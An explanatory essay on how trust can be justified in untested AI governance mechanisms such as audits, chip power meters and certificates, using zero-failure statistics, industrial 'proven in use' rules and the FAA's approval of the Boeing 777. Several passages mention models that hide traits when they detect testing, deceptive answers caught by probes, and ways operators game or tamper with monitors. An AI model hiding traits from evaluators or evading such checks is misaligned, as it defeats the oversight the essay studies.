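# How trust in untested AI governance mechanisms is built without long deployment history

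## Why new AI governance systems are not yet trusted

AI governance mechanisms are procedures and devices that check or enforce rules on artificial intelligence. For example, a government may require developers to test whether new models can help build weapons, or two states may agree to limit the systems they train. Such rules do little unless someone can check whether the developer or the other state follows them. Most of the mechanisms are new, and while some have been used lightly for a few years, others exist only as designs. Their relying parties (the regulators, rival states, customers, insurers and members of the public who act on a mechanism's results) therefore have very little operating record, meaning knowledge of a system's successes and failures in real use.

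### Audits, compute controls and certificates

In an audit, an outside party examines a company's systems, records and practices and reports whether its claims hold and whether it meets the relevant standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the first real examples. METR checked the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

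A compute control monitors or limits the use of the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI. Export restrictions on chips are a blunt example. A more precise control, described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), would put power meters in a data centre so that inspectors could compare the electricity the chips draw with the work the operator has declared.

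Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a written standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a new scheme that combines AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), with a conventional examination of a company's controls and fresh tests every quarter. Desai's own firm sells assessments of this kind. Certificates are attractive because buyers can read the result even if they couldn't follow the technical examination.

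### Trust and trustworthiness

A shortage of trust is only part of the problem. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which argues for certification, cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The survey measures trust, which is an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes this from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or institution. People can therefore distrust an institution that is trustworthy or trust one that isn't.

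In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust helps those who place it only if they place it well. Professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents refused a measles vaccine that was much safer than the disease. Following other people's trust does not help either, since fifty thousand people who buy a biscuit can all be wrong about it.

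The aim is reliance that matches the evidence. According to one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to rely on something is to plan on its happening, which a person can do while still having doubts. Reliance is also specific, in that we count on someone to do a particular thing. A regulator might reasonably rely on an audit to confirm how much computing power went into a model, but not to show that the model has no hidden goals.

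The trust deficit is the gap between how much people want to rely on a mechanism and how much reliance the evidence supports. The gap narrows when the evidence improves or when people rely on the mechanism for less, but not when publicity improves. Those who rely on the mechanism need assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim is true, based on evidence that others can check.

One part of the deficit lends itself to rough measurement. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, rank the kinds of access a checker can have to an AI system on a five-step scale that starts with watching its behaviour and rises through documents to its internal workings. For each law or standard they compare two points on the scale:

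- *A*, the access that the required evidence presupposes;
- *V*, the access that independent checkers can routinely get.

They call it an audit gap when *V* falls below *A*. They examined seven instruments closely, including the European Union's AI Act and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework, and found none where *V* reached *A* for every claim. California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from AI, scored worst because checking its claims requires access that no independent checker yet has at scale. The scores are the two researchers' own judgements, based on the access evaluators had in 2024 and 2025, so they are more useful for locating the gaps than for measuring them today.

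### Three ways to fail

A mechanism can miss violations without anyone cheating. Desai imagines an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, tests honestly and issues a favourable report, which customers then read as an endorsement of the whole system. It therefore matters what share of real violations a mechanism finds (its detection rate), but for most AI governance mechanisms nobody knows this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, acknowledges this uncertainty. Its threshold for detecting a hidden data centre, the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, comes from a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that size but not how small a facility would have to be to escape it.

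People can also game a mechanism or tamper with it. An operator might alter a sensor, or prepare false code and data that pass a spot check. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around chip-based verification until research makes substantial progress. Gaming an audit may take no technical skill. Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their packages of loans, and could switch to a more compliant agency if an analyst was reluctant. A good detection rate against careless violators is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism will catch determined ones.

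The remaining kind of failure is that the mechanism harms those it checks, or everyone else. It may leak the secrets of those it checks, or give someone power that they abuse. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power.

The worry also applies to domestic oversight. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to let the US government review their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, feared an opaque procedure in which officials could cite security as a pretext for blocking a model on political grounds, though he had not yet seen the final text. In August the White House said it had no plans to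 publish its framework for vetting models (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Secrecy might stop developers from training their models to pass the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether officials apply the tests fairly.

Fixing one of these failures can easily make another worse. An auditor with deeper access will probably catch more problems, but will also leave with more confidential information.

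### Who fears which failure

Rival states fear cheating above all. A state that restrains its own AI work while its rival secretly continues loses ground and gains no safety, so it wants a mechanism that works against an opponent with a government's resources. Nuclear arms control could offer something close to that. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Distrust between major powers could also make verification politically unacceptable, particularly at sensitive sites such as data centres and state-run research programmes, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

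Companies worry about what an inspector could take away. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are in effect the product, so anyone who copies them has the product. Honest disclosure can hurt a company too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while a rival that says little avoids that risk. These fears are reasonable but may not be decisive, since Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms.

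The public suspects that auditors serve whoever pays them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI evaluators, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Brundage and colleagues also say that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

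Independence from the AI companies is not enough to make everyone trust an evaluator. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that officials in the Trump administration distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development.

Customers and insurers cannot tell a rigorous audit from a lax one. The economist George Akerlof described a "market for lemons," in which buyers who cannot judge quality discount every seller's claims equally. If this happens with AI audits, careful auditors will get no more credit than careless ones and will have less reason to stay careful.

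Each of these fears requires different evidence. A high detection rate would partly reassure a rival state, but not a company worried about the security of its model weights. Proof that a monitoring device leaks nothing would reassure the company, but the public would still not know who chose the auditor.

### The circle between use and trust

Nobody wants to rely on an AI governance mechanism that has no track record, but it can't get one until somebody relies on it. This problem is clearest with compute controls. Many of the technologies that Baker and colleagues review have yet to be built or stress-tested, and without pilot projects and deliberate attacks to test them, they will still be unproven when states need them.

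In daily life, people learn whom to trust through small, repeated dealings. A customer learns within a few weeks whether the newsagent keeps the morning paper. O'Neill argues that this is seldom possible with institutions, because outsiders deal with them rarely and cannot see inside them, so people have to find or build indirect evidence of honesty and competence.

New systems have also acquired an operating record because a disaster made the old arrangement intolerable and governments had to rely on a replacement. This is a terrible way to acquire one. American law made approval of medicines before sale compulsory only after a preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

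People can also extend trust before it has been earned, in the hope that being trusted will bring out responsible behaviour. Philosophers call this "therapeutic trust", as when parents lend a teenager the car. It might work on a young auditing firm with a reputation to build, but it will not work on a power meter, because being trusted doesn't change how a device behaves.

AI governance already has some testing experience to draw on. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in May 2026 that its AI testing centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This work must have taught the testers a good deal about running tests, but the number of evaluations does not show how many faults they missed. Tests with little at stake are also a poor guide to how well testing would work if a company needed a favourable report to sell its product, because the company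 would then have a stronger incentive to cheat.

### Why AI is harder than most cases

Any new inspection system faces some version of this circular problem, but AI systems also change quickly. An audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues, and companies often update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them. Experience with one generation of models may not apply to the next, so a track record can become outdated while it is still being built.

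Some of the parties being inspected also have reason to deceive. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them, and they can rule out deception large enough to matter only at the highest level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

The model may also deceive, because advanced models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. Seth and Sankarapu note that a model that hides a trait during tests leaves the same record of behaviour as a model that never had it. Ordinary testing can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it has no hidden aim.

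Some evidence does support trusting new methods of checking AI systems. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which linear probes, simple statistical detectors that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the experimenters had access to the models' internals, which independent checkers do not have under current rules. And because the worst outcomes are rare, a few years without one would not show that any of these methods can prevent them.

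Governments and companies are committing to such checks anyway. California now has laws setting standards for verification organisations and creating a registry of evaluators, and nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside auditors. As Desai complains, the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the six set in December. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The hiring deadline therefore falls a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing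 their work.

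## What years of service prove and what they do not

A long record of use without a known failure is evidence that a system works, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is. It is usually weaker than people expect. For an inspection or monitoring system, it can be close to nothing, because the system reports no violations both when none occur and when it fails to detect them.

### The zero-failure bound

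Suppose a system fails with probability *r* in each unit of use, which might be a mile, an hour or an audit, and that one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that it gets through *n* units without failing is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To show that the true rate is below *r*, an evaluator needs a clean record so long that a system failing at rate *r* would rarely produce it. If "rarely" means with probability 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence level, then:

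(1 − *r*)^*n* = 1 − *C*, which gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

The approximation holds when *r* is small. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the evaluator needs about 3/*r* units of failure-free use. At 99% confidence, the evaluator needs about 4.6/*r*. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure.

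Here, 95% confidence means that a system failing at rate *r* or worse would pass the trial at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. The required trial length of 3/*r* is also a minimum, because a single failure raises it to about 4.7/*r* at the same confidence level.

By this formula, anyone who wanted to show from experience alone that some combination of audits and chip controls keeps AI disasters below one a century would need about 300 years without a disaster. Thirty countries could in principle accumulate those years in a decade, but only if their arrangements were alike and did not share a flaw that could make them all fail at once.

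### What driverless cars have shown so far

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the formula to cars. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

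Real cars will have some fatal crashes, which makes the required test distances much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars are harder to assess because they have fewer crashes to count. Meanwhile, the developer will keep changing the car, and human driving changes too: the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

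Injuries are much more common, so testing for them takes less driving. To show that their injury rate is no higher than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the hundred cars would have to drive at least 3.9 million miles without causing an injury, which would take them two months.

Ten years later, there is a real record to compare with these figures. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, where human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three where human drivers would have had 58, and both differences are far too large to be luck.

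Waymo's mileage is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles for deaths, but it does not settle how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. The minimum applies only if no deaths occur in those miles, and the benchmark covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths statistically, and it does not report them separately.

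Cars with so few serious crashes will probably also kill fewer people. Waymo supports this with simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But this inference from injuries and simulations would not cover a new kind of disaster, such as a cyberattack on many cars at once, which earlier injury figures might not reveal.

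The record is also limited in scope. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The cities have no appreciable snowfall. Waymo combines miles driven by many versions of its software. It defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research, since splitting the data would leave too few miles to analyse. To decide whether to release a new version, Waymo relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by tests, and uses the crash data only as a check afterwards.

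AI governance will probably follow the same order, settling common, minor problems long before rare, serious ones. A few years of audits could show how often auditors overlook a missing document, but would give much less evidence of whether they would notice a concealed training run.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Software that flies an aircraft has to be far more reliable than a driver. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. An engineer testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if testing 10,000 copies at once.

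Software doesn't wear out, and Butler and Finelli accept that a program is simply correct or incorrect. They still give it a failure rate because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, and so its errors do too. Some engineers reject this approach, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues that the statistical evaluation of software rests on unwarranted assumptions. If so, years of service prove even less than the formula suggests.

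Programs improve as programmers remove bugs, and Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether extrapolating that trend could replace the missing years of service. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

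The other hope is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 versions of one program and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

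A long period without joint failures can hide the fact that versions do not fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would overrate the system by a factor of about 300.

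Plans that combine several AI safeguards have the same weakness. An audit, a chip meter and a review of company records may not be independent checks, because a state that can forge the evidence for one may be able to forge it for all three. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, and a few years without a known incident could not rule it out.

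Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also concluded in 1993 that observation alone could not establish extremely high reliability in software. In their best-known calculation, an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* years without a failure should put the chance of a further *s* years without one at *t*/(*t* + *s*). After ten years without a failure, the chance of ten more is 50%, and the chance of a hundred more is only about 9%. Claiming better odds requires other evidence, which Bayesian methods can incorporate.

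AI audits don't need to be as reliable as flight software, so they can be validated with fewer cases, but far fewer cases are available. To show with 95% confidence that an audit method misses fewer than 10% of serious violations, auditors would have to catch 29 in a row. For fewer than 1%, they would have to catch 299. Most audits may contain no serious violations, so the number of audits required could be much higher. If one company in ten has a serious violation, auditors would need about 290 audits to encounter 29. The US testing centre CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, a small fraction of that number even if all of them had counted.

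### When past use counts as proof

Engineers in factories and chemical plants have had to decide when a good history is good enough. They often want to build a familiar instrument into an emergency shut-off system although nobody has formally assessed it. IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of such electronic systems, permits this if the instrument is "proven in use", and the conditions are strict. According to Part 7 of the standard, published by the IEC (2000), engineers may add up operating hours from several sites only if:

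- the software version is identical to the one they intend to use;
- the inputs it will receive are similar;
- an effective system exists for reporting and documenting failures.

Under the zero-failure bound, the highest of the standard's four safety levels requires 3 billion hours at 95% confidence. 100,000 identical devices would accumulate that many in about three and a half years. Mass-produced parts can therefore be trusted on this basis, which helps explain why engineers find the idea attractive.

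Industry guidance sets even stricter conditions. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for users to keep data that separate dangerous failures from safe ones, and records of every revision to a device's built-in software. According to the automation supplier Omron, users also need analysis and testing if the earlier conditions of use differed in any way from the new ones. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2026) points out that a history of use does not remove the need to show that the design itself is sound.

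*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) illustrates the reasons for this strictness with a hypothetical example. A supplier sells a temperature sensor whose software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. By the formula, that is enough for 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 100,000 hours, the requirement for the lowest safety level. A chip in the sensor then goes out of production, so the supplier fits a compatible one, checks it thoroughly, and sells the sensor to a new plant.

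The old plants ran at about 100°C and shut down on the rare occasions when the temperature spiked to 500°C. The new plant reaches 500°C for a few hours every day, which is still within the sensor's specification. In that heat the new chips report four errors at once, which the software has never had to handle. The error-logging code runs out of space and crashes the rest of the program. The sensor now fails every two weeks, though the standard permits only one failure in more than ten years.

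The software did run for half a million hours, but under different conditions, and the part that failed was the failure recorder. Once the supplier repairs the software, the new version starts with zero hours of service.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls the standard's own statistical guidance sparse and sometimes misleading. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) describes an ambitious claim that Loebl reviewed for the US nuclear regulator. A company wanted to use its software in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Fifty years without a failure at a single plant would show, at 95% confidence, only that the software fails less often than once in about 17 years. The same record at many plants would be stronger evidence, provided that somebody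 would have noticed any failures.

### AI mechanisms against these conditions

AI audits do badly on the requirement for an identical version. Auditors have to keep changing their tests as models change, because developers could train new models to pass the old tests. An auditing firm might argue, as Waymo does about its software, that its successive methods should be counted together as a record of the firm's skill. That argument is somewhat convincing for general competence, such as keeping good notes or protecting secrets, but less so for a specific test that worked on last year's models. A certificate has the same problem whenever its issuer revises the underlying standard.

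Compute controls could accumulate operating hours quickly, because a manufacturer might install thousands of identical power meters in data centres. But an update to the meters' software, or a new generation of chips that draws power in a different pattern, would break the continuity of that record.

The condition about similar inputs is harder for every mechanism to meet. A temperature sensor has no opponent, but in AI governance the people under inspection can study the mechanism and choose the situation in which it is most likely to fail. A cheater will look for the equivalent of the four simultaneous errors. Ten years of monitoring cooperative cloud companies would therefore reveal little about monitoring a hostile state, even with the same meters in the same kind of building. The conditions that need to be similar also include how much a company stands to lose from a bad result.

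Some failures come to light without any special effort. If a meter breaks, raises a false alarm or slows down the data centre, the operator will complain. If an audit costs too much or delays a product for months, the company will say so publicly. Years of use are therefore good evidence about such failures. If a monitor had checked 300 honest sites without raising a false alarm, we could say with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate was below 1%. That would help a company decide whether to let the monitor in.

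Missed violations, however, draw no complaints, because the company that committed them keeps quiet and the auditor doesn't know about them. Reliable recording of failures is therefore the condition that AI governance mechanisms are furthest from meeting, and the most important errors go unrecorded.

### Why a silent detector proves so little

The IEC recognised a version of this problem in ordinary electronics. Many devices contain routines that check the hardware for faults. If the hardware never breaks down during the operating period, the routines "cannot be said to have been tested", even if they ran every second for years, because there was no fault to detect.

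A year without an alarm can even be slight evidence that a detector is poor. Suppose that a serious violation occurs in 10% of years and that the detector never raises a false alarm. A good detector, which catches 90% of violations, raises an alarm in 9% of years and is silent in the other 91%. A poor one, which catches 50%, raises an alarm in 5% of years and is silent in 95%. A quiet year is therefore slightly more likely with the poor detector.

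Each quiet year shifts the odds only slightly, but the shifts add up. The good detector has a 39% chance of staying silent for ten years, and the poor one has a 60% chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after ten quiet years, put the probability that they have the poor one at about 61%. An unplugged detector fits the record even better, because it would always stay silent.

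One confirmed detection has a much larger effect than one quiet year. A detection is 1.8 times as likely in any year with the good detector as with the poor one, and it takes about 14 quiet years to cancel out its effect. A regulator should therefore be more reassured by an auditor that has caught somebody than by one that has issued only favourable reports, though people often instinctively feel the opposite.

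In practice nobody knows how often violations occur, which makes the record even harder to interpret. Years without a detected violation limit only the rate of *detected* violations, which is the violation rate multiplied by the detection rate. By the zero-failure bound, 30 such years show with 95% confidence that this product is below about 10% a year. That is compatible with a violation every ten years and a perfect detector, or with a violation every year and a detector that misses nine out of ten.

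If a relying party has sound evidence of the detection rate from some other source, it can learn something from a detector's silence about whether people are obeying the rule. In the example, the chance that a quiet year concealed a violation is about 1% with the good detector and about 5% with the poor one. The relying party cannot, however, infer the detector's quality from its silence.

Deterrence can reverse this result. In the example, violations were equally common under both detectors, but people are less likely to cheat if they expect to be caught. Suppose the good detector deters most would-be violators, so violations occur in only 2% of years, compared with 10% under the poor one. The good detector is then silent in 98.2% of years and the poor one in 95%, so a quiet record is evidence for the good detector. With these detection rates, this holds whenever the good detector brings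 violations below about 5.6% of years while the poor one leaves them at 10%.

Whether this happens depends on what potential violators believe. A dummy security camera deters shoplifters as well as a real one until somebody finds out it is fake. If two audit methods have the same reputation, they deter equally, so the original arithmetic applies again and silence slightly favours the worse method. But a rival state that has bought the same monitoring device and taken it apart will respond to the device's real weaknesses. To draw a conclusion from silence, a relying party needs to know how well informed the potential cheaters are, which they usually try to hide.

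Deterrence can also move violations without reducing them. A company that expects auditors to read its data centre's logs can rent computing power elsewhere under another name, much as Iraq kept secret nuclear work away from the facilities it had declared to inspectors. The auditors' record will then be clean, and accurate for the original site, even though the forbidden work continues at another.

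## How aviation approved an aircraft without service experience

Engine failures are easier to count than missed violations, because a pilot notices when an engine stops. Even so, aviation regulators normally required a new twin-engine airliner to stay near airports until airlines had flown it for a long time. In May 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, made an exception for the Boeing 777 and approved it to fly up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport before it had carried any paying passengers.

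### The normal route to three hours

If one engine fails, a twin-engine aircraft can fly on the other, but it has to reach an airport before that one fails too. American rules therefore kept these aircraft within an hour of an airport unless the FAA authorised them to go further. The FAA relaxed the limit to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 (FAA, 2007). The industry calls flights beyond the one-hour limit ETOPS, which originally stood for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

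To qualify for 120 minutes, an aircraft type normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide (an engine-hour is one engine running for one hour) and no more than about 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. After a year at 120 minutes, it could qualify for 180 if the rate was no more than 0.02, or one shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours. At that rate, if one engine stops and the other has to carry the aircraft alone for three hours, the second engine has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of stopping too, provided that the cause of the first shutdown does not affect it.

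The service period was also a way to find faults. The FAA investigated the cause of each shutdown, and the manufacturer had to list changes that would prevent a recurrence. Any replacement for service experience would have to find faults as well as measure reliability.

Boeing applied for certification of the 777 in June 1990 and wanted 180-minute approval from the first day of service. The FAA had no procedure for this, so it wrote one.

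### The five elements

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) required five elements in place of service experience, the first of which concerned design. Earlier aircraft had to be able to keep flying safely after losing an engine, so their designers had not made preventing that loss a major aim. Boeing now had to design the engines and their supporting systems so that faults would not cause a shutdown.

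Boeing also had to list the relevant problems on its earlier aircraft and, where possible, problems with the same suppliers' parts on other manufacturers' aircraft, and show what it had changed to prevent each one. One commenter objected that new technology has no past problems to learn from. The FAA replied that some lessons are general, such as designing connectors so that mechanics can't plug them into the wrong place.

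Next, one engine of each type had to run for 3,000 test cycles on the ground, each imitating the demands of one flight. For each engine type, a complete aircraft also had to make 1,000 flights that simulated airline service, with mechanics following the ordinary maintenance manuals. On at least 500 of those flights, it had to carry an engine that had already run thousands of cycles, because a ground test cannot reproduce conditions at altitude. Guy Norris reported in *Flight International* that United Airlines, the first customer, ran 90 of the cycles as a simulated airline operation.

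The fourth element was demonstrated reliability. Failures during the test flights had to be similar in type and frequency to those on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval. A board drawn from many FAA offices judged whether they met this standard. If a serious problem required a major redesign, the FAA could delay approval or approve the aircraft for a shorter distance.

Finally, Boeing had to set up a system for tracking problems. It had to fix every problem that could affect the safety of these flights, and show that the fix worked, before the FAA would approve the aircraft. Reporting then continued for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service. The normal route required the same number of hours before approval, so the FAA had in effect moved the service period to after approval. During those hours, the manufacturers also had to keep running a test engine of each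 type that had more use than any in the fleet, so that they would see wear on the ground before it affected passengers.

The FAA said that no single element was sufficient, but that the five together were an acceptable substitute for airline service.

### Why 3,000 cycles

The figure of 3,000 came from the FAA's records. On aircraft that had gone through the normal process, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had occurred within 3,000 cycles. The FAA concluded that the tests would reveal "virtually all potential causes of inflight shutdowns".

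This conclusion was too strong. The records described whole fleets, while the ground test used one engine of each type. Suppose a fault stops one engine in 50 during its first 3,000 cycles. That fault would count towards the 99%, but a single test engine would have only a 2% chance of developing it. The test could reliably find only the faults that nearly every engine of that design would develop.

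The FAA had some reason to think these faults mattered most. In its experience, parts that were less reliable than predicted usually had a basic flaw in design or manufacture that more thorough testing could have found, and random breakdowns had contributed little to the shortfall.

### The objections

Two of the seven parties who commented on the FAA's proposal opposed 180-minute approval without any service experience. One did not say how much service it wanted, but insisted that simulated experience had to be a suitable substitute for actual service. The other would have accepted 120-minute approval at the start, but wanted the FAA to withhold 180-minute approval until the aircraft had flown 20,000 engine-hours if its engines were derived from existing technology, or 50,000 if the technology was new.

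The FAA answered that it had already accounted for each element's limits, and that the elements together made up for the missing service experience. It also refused to distinguish new engines from derivatives of existing ones, because the industry had never agreed on how to tell them apart.

Another commenter objected that the reliability ETOPS requires is too high for a test programme to demonstrate directly. The zero-failure bound supports this, since showing with 95% confidence that the shutdown rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours would take about 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. If each of the 1,000 test flights had lasted three hours, the two engines would have accumulated 6,000 engine-hours. Engines with five times the permitted shutdown rate would complete that many hours without a shutdown more than half the time.

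The same arithmetic weakens the case for the extra service that the objector wanted. An engine exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of completing 50,000 hours without a shutdown. Even the usual 250,000 hours would meet the 95% standard only if the fleet had at most one shutdown in that time.

The FAA accepted the statistical point, so it did not include a numerical shutdown rate in the conditions. It relied instead on a looser pattern from past programmes, in which aircraft with fewer design problems during certification generally had fewer in service. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on the new aircraft being similar to the old ones.

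European regulators were more cautious about the same aircraft. According to Norris, they said they would allow no more than 120 minutes at first, and would want 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before granting 180 minutes to the version with General Electric engines. Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* describes them as balking at "ETOPS out of the box". Some pilots and passenger groups also criticised the quick American approval, although the International Airline Passengers Association said Boeing had satisfied its concerns, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet* (1995).

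The FAA approved the version with Pratt & Whitney engines on 30 May 1995, and United began flying it between London and Washington on 7 June, FlightGlobal reported. The FAA approved the General Electric and Rolls-Royce versions in October 1996.

### How the 777 performed

The FAA later reviewed how well its method had worked and published the results in the Federal Register (2003). Every engine type went at least its first year of service without an in-flight shutdown. Shutdown rates then rose, as this table shows.

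| Engine | Peak shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours (12-month average) | Month of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney PW4000 | 0.018 | October 1996 |
| Rolls-Royce Trent | 0.016 | December 1997 |
| General Electric GE90 | 0.021 | July 1998 |

The FAA described these rates as within the 0.02 standard, though the GE90 exceeded it slightly for one month. By January 2000, more than 200 Boeing 777s were in service and had accumulated over two million engine-hours, with a combined rate of 0.007, according to the FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000). Based on this record, the FAA decided to let 777s fly up to 207 minutes from an airport in the North Pacific when conditions ruled out a 180-minute route.

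The shutdown rates make the process look better than it was. The review lists 24 problems in the first few years but labels only eight as in-flight shutdowns. The problems included a failed bearing, cracked gearbox housings and a sheared oil pump shaft. In one case, mechanics upgrading the fleet had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line, and the same mistake contributed to another shutdown six weeks later. If all 24 problems had led to shutdowns, the rates would have been significantly higher. The FAA worried at the time that its new process had missed faults it should have caught.

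When the manufacturers took the engines apart after the 3,000-cycle tests, they noticed parts in unusual condition but classed them as minor deviations. Some of the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions in service. The FAA concluded that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the early engine faults. The small defects in the single test engine were therefore useful evidence even though it had not failed, but the engineers had not asked how those defects might develop. In 2003 the FAA made a complete teardown compulsory and required manufacturers to analyse the possible consequences of anything abnormal.

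The flight test had a different weakness, which was that most of the flights were short. The FAA had required many flights because engines are most likely to shut down during take-off and climb, and only 91 of the 1,000 cycles lasted two hours or more. But a shutdown is most dangerous during the long cruise far from land, where trapped water can freeze in ways that a test at sea level would not reveal. The FAA replaced the fixed number of flights with a programme of long flights, diversions on one engine, and repeated exposure to humid weather on the ground followed by hours in the cold at altitude.

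The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 777 Series Airplanes* (2003) required crews of 777s with Rolls-Royce Trent 800 engines to keep the engine anti-ice system on whenever they met or expected icing conditions, because otherwise the engines could take in ice and both could shut down. The FAA issued the directive, which addressed a potential common-cause failure, more than six years after it had approved those engines for ETOPS.

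### A clean start that did not last

The 777's success could have been partly luck, and three engine types are a small sample. The FAA therefore compared the 777 with the next generation of the Boeing 737, which entered service in December 1997. Boeing had asked for early approval of this aircraft too, but without the full flight test. The FAA refused because in 1994 it did not know whether the 777 programme would succeed. It later agreed to a compromise in which Boeing would carry out most of the other elements and the fleet would accumulate 15,000 engine-hours before Boeing asked for approval for 120 minutes.

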